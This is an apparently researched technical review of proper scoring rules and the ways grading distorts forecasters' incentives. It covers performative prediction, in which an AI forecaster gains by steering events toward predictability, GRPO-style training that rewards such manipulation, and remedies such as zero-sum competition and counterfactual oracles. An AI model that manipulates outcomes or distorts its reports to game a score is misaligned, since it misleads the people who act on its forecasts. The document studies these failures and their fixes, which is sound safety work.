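People who judge forecasters only on disasters that happened give every other outcome a weight of zero, which is the extreme case. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations and compared a forecaster who knew the true distribution of each one with an "extremist" who shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5. Over all observations, the average logarithmic penalty was 1.22 for the perfect forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. When they counted only the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower penalty, 1.88 against 2.30.

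If the designer knows the weights, the grader can apply the forecaster's best distortion itself, as Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization*. With weights of 2 and 1, the grader converts a report of 0.7 into 0.82 and then scores the converted number with the same weights. The forecaster then gets the best available result by reporting honestly. This method makes any rule proper as long as a best report exists for every belief.

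The repaired rule can still ignore part of the report. In the three-outcome example with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and weights of 0, 1 and 1, the repaired logarithmic rule scores only the relative sizes of the second and third entries, so a report of (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) gets the same score as the true probabilities. Lerch and colleagues describe an alternative, the censored likelihood score, which treats everything outside the region of interest as a single outcome and also scores the probability the forecaster gave that outcome. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* extends censoring to other proper rules.

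Designers can also introduce outcome-dependent weights without noticing. Standard GRPO does this by dividing rewards by their spread within a group, because the spread differs between outcomes.

Skill scores are an older case. Under a Brier skill score with a reference forecast of 0.3, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3. The skill score divides the forecaster's squared error by the reference's, which is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, so the two outcomes get weights of 1/0.49 and 1/0.09. Multiplying these weights by the forecaster's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 1.43 and 3.33, and the best report is 1.43/(1.43 + 3.33) = 0.30.

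Murphy distinguished this individual skill score from a collective one, which adds up the forecaster's errors and the reference's errors over many forecasts before dividing one total by the other. Any single outcome then has little effect on the denominator. If the forecaster in the example answers ten independent questions and believes 0.7 on each, its best report is about 0.675. With a hundred questions, it is about 0.698, which fits Murphy's finding that the collective score is approximately strictly proper for collections of at least 100 forecasts.

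Dividing a score by a reference is harmless when the divisor is constant. Jolliffe and Stephenson note in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that this holds if the grader takes the event's long-run frequency from other data. If that frequency is 0.3, for example, the divisor is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 whatever the outcome. If the grader instead estimates the frequency from the events it is scoring, the divisor depends on the outcomes again. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference is also harmless.

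### Weights that depend on the report

Giving confident forecasts more weight can reward dishonest reports. Suppose the grader multiplies the halved Brier score, −(q − y)², by |2q − 1|, which is 0 for a report of 0.5 and 1 for a report of 0 or 1. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of −0.21 × 0.4 = −0.084 if it reports 0.7. If it reports 0.5 instead, the weight is zero and it scores 0, the highest possible score.

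If the grader adds 1 to the score before weighting it, so that all scores are positive, the incentive reverses and the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. The honest report has an expected score of 0.79 × 0.4 = 0.316, while a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.70. Adding a constant doesn't change the incentive under an ordinary proper rule.

A short calculation explains both results. The expected score is the weight w(q) times the unweighted expected score. Under a smooth proper rule, the unweighted expected score peaks at the honest report, q = p, so its slope there is zero. The slope of the product at that point is therefore w′(p)G(p), where G is the honest expected score. Unless one of these factors is zero, a small lie in one direction raises the expected score. A forecaster who expects a negative score moves towards reports with less weight, and one who expects a positive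 score moves towards reports with more. This problem remains even if the weight function and the rule are fixed long before the forecast.

A widely used example from machine learning is focal loss, which trainers use to focus image classifiers on difficult cases. It multiplies the logarithmic penalty by (1 − q_y)^γ, where q_y is the probability given to the correct class, so the weight depends on both the report and the outcome. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not strictly proper for any positive γ. The reports that minimize expected loss still rank the classes correctly, but if the largest reported probability is between 0.5 and 1, it is too low. For two classes and γ = 2, a true probability of 0.7 leads to a report of about 0.58.

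In this case the distortion is reversible. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the reported ones, turning 0.58 back into 0.7. They also discuss why focal loss can improve calibration in practice even though it is improper. Neural networks are often overconfident, so a loss that lowers their confidence can partly cancel the error. This improvement depends on the network's errors and does not guarantee incentive compatibility.

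Other report-dependent weights make it impossible to recover the forecaster's belief from the report. Under the first |2q − 1| rule, for example, every belief leads to a report of 0.5. Brehmer and Gneiting's method would produce a rule that gives every report a score of 0, which is proper but useless. They also give a case with no best report, in which a forecaster states a mean and a variance and the grader divides the squared error by the stated variance. Stating a larger variance always lowers the expected penalty, so if the grader caps the variance, the forecaster states the cap. Adding the logarithm of the stated variance to the penalty solves this, because the sum is the logarithmic score of a normal distribution, up to a constant and a factor of two.

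### Letting the forecaster choose the weight or the rule

A forecaster might instead state its weight separately, like a stake in a bet. If it does so before the outcome is known, and the formula does not link the stake to the report, its expected score is w Σᵢ pᵢS(q, i). For any positive w, the best report is still the forecaster's actual belief, p, but it has reasons to choose its stakes selectively.

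Under the halved Brier score, which is never positive, a forecaster that sets its own stakes will stake as little as it can on every question. Adding 0.25 to the score fixes this, because the honest expected score becomes 0.25 − p(1 − p), which is zero for a coin flip and positive otherwise. But if the forecaster's total stake is limited, it will still put all of it on the easy questions. Its expected score per unit of stake is 0.2025 on a question where it believes 0.95, and 0.01 where it believes 0.6. Changing the rule can keep the forecaster from staking the minimum on everything, but someone else has to set the stakes if its effort is to be spread across questions.

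A stake chosen after the outcome is much more harmful. Suppose we add 0.25 to the forecaster's score and let the forecaster double the total once it knows what happened. If it reported more than 0.5, the total is positive only if the event happened, so it doubles the total only then. The score therefore has a weight of 2 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who believes 0.7 again reports 0.82.

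This is already a choice between two strictly proper rules, since doubling a proper rule gives another one. A choice between rules of different shapes has similar effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, a report of 0.7 scores 0.919 under the spherical rule and 0.910 under the quadratic rule, 1 − (q − y)², if the event happens. If it doesn't, the report scores 0.394 under the spherical rule and 0.510 under the quadratic. A forecaster who can pick the rule afterwards will use the spherical rule if the event happens and the quadratic rule if it doesn't, so with a belief of 0.7 its best report is about 0.72. The option is harmless only if the choice never depends on the outcome. For example, the halved Brier score is never lower than the logarithmic score, so a forecaster offered those two always picks Brier and stays honest.

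If the designer knows all the scoring options, it can treat "the better of the two scores" as one fixed rule and make it proper using Brehmer and Gneiting's method. If the forecaster can keep proposing new rules or weights after the event, there is no fixed formula to correct, and the only remedy is to commit to the rule and weights beforehand.

Even when every forecast is honest, a developer who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can sometimes choose which model wins. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose events happen 5% of the time, and one model always says 0.1% while another always says 15%. Under the halved Brier score, the first model does better, with an expected loss 0.0024 higher than that of a forecaster who always says 5%, compared with 0.0100 higher for the second. Under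 the logarithmic rule, the first model does worse, with a gap of 0.148 compared with 0.051 for the second.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Declining a question is the same as giving it zero weight. If the forecaster decides whether to decline before the outcome, its answers stay honest, but which questions it answers depends on how the grader combines the scores.

A forecaster judged on its average score should answer a question only if it expects to beat its current average. For example, if its average halved Brier score is −0.16, it should answer only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8, because an honest answer of p has an expected score of −p(1 − p). *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves the rule for any average and also shows that some honest answers are certain to lower the average. For this forecaster, any report between 0.4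 and 0.6 does so whatever the outcome, even if the report is exactly the true probability.

Under a total score, the forecaster should answer a question if its expected score is above zero. With the plain halved Brier score, that means answering nothing. Adding 0.25 to each score gives every honest answer an expected score of at least zero. Under an average score, the same addition doesn't change which questions the forecaster should answer, because it raises the current average and the score on the next question by the same amount. If the addition is so large that a 50% answer earns 0.75, a forecaster judged on its total gains by answering as many questions as it can find, including those it knows nothing about.

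Scoring forecasters relative to one another creates a similar problem. Sempere and Lawsen show that when the grader subtracts the other participants' average score, someone who knows nothing can gain by reporting the average of the others' forecasts. If two others report 0.5 and 0.9, reporting 0.7 gives a halved Brier score 0.04 better than their average whether or not the event happens. Adding up these relative scores therefore rewards copying the crowd on every question, while averaging them discourages answering where the crowd is already nearly right. If the crowd gives 5% to an event that a forecaster knows is impossible, the forecaster can gain only 0.0025 by answering, which would lower any larger average lead.

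Selection also makes average scores hard to interpret. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. The simplest remedy is to make everyone answer every question. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in each missing answer with the crowd's median and averaging over all questions. A forecaster then gains by answering wherever it expects to beat the median, however uncertain the event. Both remedies need a list of questions that the forecaster cannot edit. If it could remove questions after seeing the outcomes, it would remove its misses, giving each hit a weight of 1 and each miss a weight of 0. The best report would then be complete certainty.

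The way questions are selected can also distort scores. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark in which models forecast events in simulated worlds, draws questions from every band of true probability, although the candidates cluster at the ends of the range used. Suppose a designer spreads the true probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who is unaware of the selection reports the average probability among unselected worlds, q̄. The forecaster's expected squared error relative to the true probability is 1/12 + (q̄ − ½)². For q̄ = 0.2 this is 0.173, while someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.083. The better-informed forecaster scores worse because the designer selected questions by the quantity the forecaster was trying to predict. Selecting on something stated in the question, such as how far ahead the forecast looks, would not have this effect.

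The problem was small in the benchmark itself. Reweighting 750 questions from the strategy game FreeCiv to undo the selection barely changed the mean score or the ranking of 24 models.

### Revising a report and choosing when to speak

If a grader scores only the last report, the forecaster has no reason to be accurate before then. If that report can come after the outcome is known, a forecaster who said 0.7 for months can switch to 1 when the event happens and get a perfect score. Replacing one strictly proper rule with another won't help, since they all give their best score to a forecast that is certain and correct. The grader needs a deadline that falls before the outcome can become known.

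Scoring the forecast on every day gives the forecaster a reason to be honest throughout, provided each day's weight is fixed. Sempere and Lawsen found that this condition failed in the scoring on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, which averaged a forecaster's scores over the time a question had been open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question closes as a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks makes up the entire score, a weight of 1. If it does not, that forecast makes up only 2/52 of the score, a weight of about 0.038. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by initially reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.038) ≈ 0.74, or 74%.

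Dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length solves the problem. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 in both cases, and the total works like the sum of scores from separate daily questions, each scored with a proper rule. Questions that close early therefore count for less, which surprises some users.

Incentives can also fail when several forecasters speak in turn. Prediction markets often use a market scoring rule, which pays each forecaster the difference between its score and that of the forecast it replaces. This payment is proper for anyone who speaks once, but *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert who can speak twice earns more on average, under the logarithmic rule, by staying silent at first. Each signal about a quantity x is either x + ε or x − ε, with equal probability, and anyone who sees both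 kinds can work out x exactly. The expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. If the expert reveals the first signal, there is a 50% chance that the public will know x on Monday. If the expert stays silent, there is a 75% chance of being able to announce x on Tuesday and be paid for the whole improvement in the forecast.

Ban finds that when forecasters' signals are jointly normal, the logarithmic rule makes prompt honesty optimal if their correlation is low. The quadratic rule never does so for repeated predictions. Ban's preferred remedy is to shrink the payment for a report the later it comes, which restores prompt honesty in these settings unless the signals are perfectly correlated. Paying everyone according to the final forecast also makes honesty optimal, but it doesn't encourage anyone to report early and it pays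 people who contribute nothing.

### Forecasters that value the score non-linearly

Even with every part of the grading fixed, a forecaster may care about something other than its average score. Suppose it receives 1 − (q − y)² dollars and values money by its square root, so each extra cent matters less than the one before. If its belief is 0.7, its best report is about 0.65, because it gives up some expected money to reduce the loss from being wrong. If it valued money by its square instead, its best report would be 1.

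In each case the forecaster behaves as though the outcomes had different weights. An outcome's weight is the value of one more unit of score, given the score the forecaster would receive if that outcome occurred. For the square root, an extra unit is worth more when the score is low, so the forecaster puts extra weight on the outcome it considers less likely. A trainer who squares a proper score before averaging it makes the same change to the incentives, even if the system has no attitude to risk.

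Prizes for the top places are an extreme case, because the value of the score jumps at a threshold. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true distribution of every answer and competed against 30 others. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it forecast honestly, and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of its five forecasts. The distortion lowers the average score but makes it more variable, which helps when only an unusually good score wins a prize. Adding questions reduces the incentive to distort.

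Changing the payment fixes this, but commitment does not, because the problem lies in how the forecaster values the score. A designer who knows that valuation can invert it when setting the payments. One who doesn't can use the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. A report of 0.7 would then win with probability 0.91 if the event happened and 0.51 if it did not. Whatever value the forecaster puts on the prize, its expected value rises linearly with the chance of winning, so honesty is optimal again.

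Sempere and Lawsen recommend a version of this for tournaments, in which a better score earns more tickets in a lottery. The correction is only approximate when everyone competes for the same prize, because a player's own tickets also increase the total number in the draw, but the effect is small if there are many players. A third option is to leave the payment alone and correct the reports. In 2009 work cited by Ban, Offerman and colleagues measured how a person reports on events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, and used the resulting curve to translate that person's other reports back into beliefs.

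## What theory says when the AI decides or influences the outcome

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by giving "yes" a probability of q. The grader has no outside answer, so it draws the label from that forecast, choosing "yes" with probability q and "no" otherwise. Even if the grader fixed the rule, the weight and the deadline in advance, and the model aims only to maximize its average score, the model does best by reporting a probability of 0 or 1.

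### Labels drawn from the forecaster's own report

Because the report itself sets the outcome probabilities, the expected score is Σᵢ qᵢ S(q, i). This is G(q), the honest expected score for whatever belief the model chooses to state. For a yes-or-no question, the three standard rules give:

| Reported probability | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.500 | 0.707 |
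| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.420 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | −0.180 | 0.906 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here, moving the report from 0.7 towards 1 raises the expected score under all three rules, whereas it would lower the score if outside events fixed the chance at 0.7.

Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't help. Every such rule has a strictly convex G, which is always highest at a corner of the set of possible reports, where one outcome has probability 1. Under the three standard rules the corners tie, so the answer the model becomes sure of depends on where training starts. G is flat at 0.5 and rises on both sides, so training pushes a model that starts at 0.55 towards 1 and one that starts at 0.45 towards 0. Even a small bonus can break the tie. If events decided the label, an extra 0.01 whenever the label is "yes" would not change the best report, but here it makes a certain "yes" the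 single best report, whatever the facts are.

A calibration check would not detect any of this. In this arrangement, a forecast of 70% comes true 70% of the time, so every report is accurate, but none contains any information about the world. Training a model on its own labels comes close to this extreme case, and a later section covers the experiments.

### Predictions that change the event

More often, a forecast influences an event without deciding it. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. One example in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) is a credit-risk model that leads customers to change their finances to suit it. The early theory of scoring rules explicitly excluded such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy's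 1956 paper assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

For example, suppose an event happens with probability f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q when the published forecast is q. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the probability it produces. The table shows expected penalties, so lower is better. The Brier column uses the halved version, (q − y)².

| Report | Resulting chance | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
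|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | ∞ |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.123 | 0.460 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 | 0.584 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Reports above 0.5 mirror those below it, so a report of 1 also has an expected Brier penalty of 0.10. The only accurate report, 0.5, therefore has the highest expected penalty. This penalty is the sum of the event's unpredictability, f(1 − f), and the squared error of the report, (q − f)². A report of 0.5 has no error but leaves the event as unpredictable as possible, at 0.25. A report of 0 has a squared error of 0.01 but reduces the unpredictability to 0.09.

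The spherical rule also favours reports of 0 and 1, which have an expected score of 0.900, compared with 0.707 for the accurate report. The logarithmic rule deters the forecaster from reporting 0 or 1 because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, but the best low report is still about 0.04, where the true chance is about 0.13.

When a forecast influences the event, more than one forecast can be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are fixed points, meaning that the chance of a run equals the forecast. Convexity again favours the extremes, so 0.6 scores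 worse than at least one of the other two under any strictly proper rule. Under the Brier score, however, the AI does best by forecasting a run with certainty, which makes the actual chance 94.6%, even though a forecast of 0.1 would have been exactly right.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the outcome can depend on the forecast in such a way that p is the only fixed point (the only forecast that is accurate once made), yet a different report earns a higher expected score. They also show that if the relation between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relations, then with probability one no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and optimal.

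### How far the best report can be from the truth

For yes-or-no questions, the size of the error follows from the tangent formula. The expected score is G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q). Raising the report slightly changes it at the rate

G″(q)(f(q) − q) + f′(q)G′(q).

The first term pulls the report towards the true chance. The second is the gain from making the event more predictable, and it is still there when the report is accurate. The best report short of the extremes balances the two terms, so its error is

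q − f(q) = f′(q) · G′(q)/G″(q).

Here f′ is the forecaster's influence, meaning how far the chance moves per unit of change in the report, and it equals 0.8 in the running example. The scoring rule enters the formula only through the ratio of its curve's slope to its curvature. Under Brier that ratio is q − 0.5, so the error is never more than half the influence. Under the logarithmic rule the ratio never exceeds 0.224, so the maximum error is less than half of Brier's. These are the two-outcome versions of a general bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove for any number of outcomes. When the influence is below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most the error bound divided by one minus the influence.

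Modest influence can produce a large error. If the fixed point is 0.8 and the influence is 0.1, the best report under the Brier score is about 0.84, while the event's true chance is 0.80. With an influence of 0.3, the best report is 1, although the event's true chance is then only 0.86.

The formula also suggests that a designer can reduce the error by choosing a curve whose slope is small relative to its curvature. For the exponential curve G(q) = e^(Kq), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere. In the running example, setting K to 0.8/0.01 = 80 keeps the error at 0.01, so the best report is 0.55 and the true chance is 0.54. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules to prove that, for yes-or-no questions where the influence has a known limit, a designer can make the best report as accurate as desired.

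This guarantee makes the incentive very uneven. With K = 80, a given misreport lowers the expected score about 600,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A human expert paid by this rule could lose a huge sum in the first case and almost nothing in the second, and a model trained on it might barely learn to forecast near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

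With three or more outcomes, this repair fails too. G is then a bowl above a triangle of possible reports, and a forecaster can move sideways along a contour line, where G doesn't change. The bowl's curvature in that direction equals its uphill slope divided by the radius of the contour's bend. Making the bowl steeper therefore raises slope and curvature together, and their ratio stays equal to that radius. A contour that encloses a circle of a given size must somewhere bend at least as gently as that circle, so no rule can keep the ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which a sideways misreport along such a stretch moves the outcome probabilities uphill, towards greater predictability, and the forecaster gains more from this than it loses by misreporting.

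However, the proof establishes only a small unavoidable error, about 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak. The theorem therefore rules out arbitrary accuracy but doesn't show that the best possible rule would be badly inaccurate.

Their simulations give a better idea of typical errors under the Brier score. With two outcomes and a linear influence, the worst error equals the theoretical maximum for any influence up to 0.5. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear worlds and solved 948 within the time limit. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was above 0.138. The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with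 the strength of the influence (0.31). These results show that errors of this size can occur without a contrived set-up, although the random worlds don't model any real audience.

### Audits and experts with a stake in the decision

A grader might try to deter manipulation with fines. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a forecaster who faces an audit. The expected fine grows with the gap between the report and the original chance, which is the chance before anyone saw the forecast. In the "drift" version of the model, the forecast pulls the chance part of the way towards itself. In the running example, the original chance is 0.5 and the drift is 0.8, so a report of q moves the chance 80% of the way from 0.5 to q. An expected fine of c(q − 0.5)² then makes 0.5 the best report under the Brier score if c is above 0.6.

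That success depends on the original chance being 0.5, where G is flat. If it is 0.8 and the drift is 0.1, the best report falls from 0.84 without audits to 0.817 with c = 1 and 0.803 with c = 10, but it never reaches 0.8. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper rule and every size of fine. For a tiny misreport, a squared fine is almost zero and smaller than the gain from pushing the event towards certainty. A fine proportional to the misreport would avoid this problem, if someone could levy it.

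Chan also models "reversion", in which an extreme forecast pulls the chance of an event back towards one half. A near-certain forecast of an election win, for example, might keep the winner's supporters at home. In the numerical results, forecasters understate their confidence under reversion, whereas they exaggerate it under drift. Under reversion, a report that Chan counts as honest can also be inaccurate. If the original chance is 0.8, reporting 0.8 counts as honest but lowers the chance to 0.69.

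No standard rule produced the most honest reports in every case. Chan proposes paying a constant amount and relying entirely on the audit, so that the forecaster does best by reporting the original probability. This requires an auditor who can recognise that probability and who would therefore have little need for the forecast. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

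A forecaster may also have a stake in what people do with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and the forecast can affect the mayor's decision but not the weather. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 50%, and the booking is worth 0.1 to the forecaster on the scale of the halved Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% expects a score of −0.24 from reporting 40%. Reporting just over 50% lowers the expected score to about −0.25 but adds the 0.1, for a total of about −0.15.

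Boutilier proposes subtracting the expert's benefit from the payment. If the mayor deducts 0.1 whenever the booking goes to the hall, the expert earns −0.25 by lying and −0.24 by being honest. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form, a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision taken. The expert doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, only that the mayor will make the deduction. The mayor may have to pay extra to get the expert to take part, because an expert whose preferred decision was likely anyway could do better by staying silent.

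The mayor has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain, but a rough estimate still helps. If the hall is worth 0.11 to the forecaster and the mayor deducts 0.10, the forecaster gains 0.01 by changing the decision, and lies only when the true belief is within 0.1 of the threshold. Lies in this range do little damage because the mayor is nearly indifferent between the two venues there. Boutilier derives general bounds on the size of the misreport and on the decision maker's loss.

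### Objectives that seek self-consistent predictions

A trainer can also change what counts as the best report instead of correcting the payment. A report is stable if no other report would have scored better against the outcome probabilities it produces. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. In the running example, 0.5 is stable but 0 is not, because reporting 0 makes the probability of the event 10%, and the best report would then be 0.1.

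Repeated retraining is one way to search for such reports. The trainer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, fits the next forecast to that frequency and repeats. In the running example, forecasts that start at 0.9 go to 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, and they approach 0.5 because each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance. Oesterheld and colleagues show similar results for no-regret learners and prediction markets. If a learner's average regret, measured on the outcomes its own forecasts produced, goes to zero, then its average error does too. A prediction market ends up near a fixed point if no trader has much weight in it.

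Whether training has this property depends on how the trainer computes the updates. One method draws an outcome, holds it fixed and moves the stated probability in the direction that would have scored better on it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, on average, this update doesn't account for the forecast's influence and is zero only at a fixed point. Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, instead sample whole forecasts and reinforce the ones that scored well. If each sampled forecast has its own effect on the event, these methods push the model towards the manipulative report. Trainers commonly use policy-gradient methods for language models that write their forecasts as text, because they can't differentiate a score through the text.

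A model trained only on past events gets no reward for influencing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways such a model could still come to influence outcomes. It might learn to search for the report with the highest expected score, then keep doing so after deployment, when its reports do affect outcomes. Developers who keep the models that score best in live use would also select for influence, even if no single training update rewards it.

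Stability has limits as a goal, because fixed points may not exist if people respond abruptly. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Many cases are certain to occur unless distancing is imposed, which prevents them, so every forecast is wrong. If people respond smoothly, at least one fixed point always exists, but there may be several, and the starting forecast then determines which one retraining reaches. For the bank, retraining from any forecast below 0.6 settles at 0.1, while retraining from above 0.6 settles at 0.9. Both forecasts are honest, but depositors would much prefer the first. When the grader draws labels from the report itself, every report is a fixed point, so requiring stability doesn't rule out any of them.

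### Forecasting each action and competing for accuracy

If a forecast affects the world only through someone's decision, the forecaster can give a separate probability for each possible decision. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster would predict few cases with distancing and many without it, and both predictions are correct whatever the policymakers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when its conditions cover every route by which the forecast can influence the outcome.

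Correct answers then exist, but a proper score still doesn't elicit them. In an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010, action A gives a good result with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25, and the decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks A, and the forecaster expects a halved Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 0.2 chance, the decision maker picks B, and the forecaster expects a better score of −0.19 because B's result is easier to predict. The false forecast for A is never tested because nobody takes that action. Boeken and colleagues prove that every ordinary scoring rule in a very broad class has this kind of failure for at least one way in which decisions might respond to forecasts.

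Hudson solves the problem by having two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, and the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters in the example say 0.2 for A. The decision maker picks B, and both get zero. Either can gain by switching to the honest 0.5, because the decision maker then picks A and the honest forecaster beats the other by an expected 0.09. If both are honest, a forecaster who lowers its number for A to 0.2 can't prevent A from being chosen and loses an expected 0.09. Making the result more predictable would raise both scores equally and leave the difference unchanged.

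Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision maker picks the best action and all forecasters honestly report the probabilities of its outcomes. Among rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters symmetrically, only this zero-sum form guarantees this. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the decision maker sticks to the announced way of combining conflicting forecasts. Hudson offers alternatives to believing the most favourable forecast, such as averaging when there are two forecasters.

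The same subtraction also fixes the running example. Suppose two forecasters report q₁ and q₂, and the public responds to their average. With halved Brier scores, the first forecaster's expected lead over the second is 0.2(q₁ − q₂)(1 − q₁ − q₂), so its best report is 0.5 whatever the second reports.

GRPO can have a similar effect because it subtracts the average score of a group of replies. Suppose a group contains two replies, 0 and 0.5, and the trainer publishes one at random and scores both against the resulting event. The reply of 0.5 has an expected score of −0.25 whichever reply is published. The reply of 0 has an expected score of −0.10 if it is published and −0.50 if it isn't, an average of −0.30, so training favours the accurate reply, 0.5. If each reply instead produces its own event, for example in a separate simulation, the expected scores are −0.25 for 0.5 and −0.10 for 0, so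 training favours the misreport. The full GRPO reward also divides by the spread of the scores, which can introduce the outcome-dependent weights described earlier.

Hudson tested zero-sum training on a small artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a simulated decision maker used a network's forecasts to choose an action. The training updates accounted for the forecasts' effect on that choice, which gave the network an incentive to manipulate it. Under ordinary training, the network became most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about that point. Under zero-sum training, where the network competed against a copy of itself, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving. Competition also removed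 manipulation that a network had already learned. Hudson acknowledges that the work still lacks results from more realistic environments and a theory for forecasters with different information.

Two further remedies apply to a single forecaster. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 rewarding the forecaster in proportion to how well the decision turns out. The forecaster then doesn't gain by steering towards a worse action, but has no strict reason to state the exact probability. Boeken and colleagues add a small proper score to supply that reason. If success is worth 1 in the example, the designer can add 0.2 times a Brier score scaled from 0 to 1. The forecaster then gets 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 for honesty and about 0.41 for steering towards B. The weight of 0.2 has to stay below the difference in value between the actions, which is 0.25 here, so the designer needs to know something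 about that difference. The designer also needs to be able to measure success.

The other remedy removes the reward for predictability itself. In a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online post about the work of Oesterheld and colleagues, a reader suggested looking for a "skill-free" rule. If that means a rule under which every honest forecast has the same expected score, no strictly proper rule for a single outcome qualifies, because its G would have to be both flat and strictly convex. Boeken and colleagues get around this by observing several outcomes under the same forecast. With n outcomes, of which a fraction p̂ are "yes", their penalty for a report q is

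(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average, this penalty equals the squared gap between the report and the true chance, and it excludes the event's own unpredictability. In the running example, the expected penalty is 0.01 for a report of 0 and zero for a report of 0.5, so the accurate report has the lower expected penalty. Two outcomes are enough to create the incentive, but any single penalty based on so few is very noisy. A lender that gives many similar borrowers the same default probability could use this method if their defaults were independent. The method can't grade a forecast of a one-off event such as a change in tariffs.

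### Scoring only predictions that nobody reads

A forecast that nobody sees can't influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this idea to train an oracle, which in this literature means an AI that only answers questions. They call their scheme the counterfactual oracle. Usually, people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of zero. On a small, random share of occasions, a system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

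The oracle's expected reward depends only on the hidden occasions, when its answer cannot affect the probability of the outcome. The ordinary guarantee therefore applies again, and the best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward. A later variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) hides the answer only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so people always get an answer.

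The drawback is that the counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world without the forecast. Suppose the event in the running example has a 0.3 chance if nobody publishes anything. The oracle reports 0.3, and once people read that, the chance becomes 0.34. The gap can be much larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company's profit after a published forecast was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The profit formula implies that every published forecast was too low by 30% of its own value.

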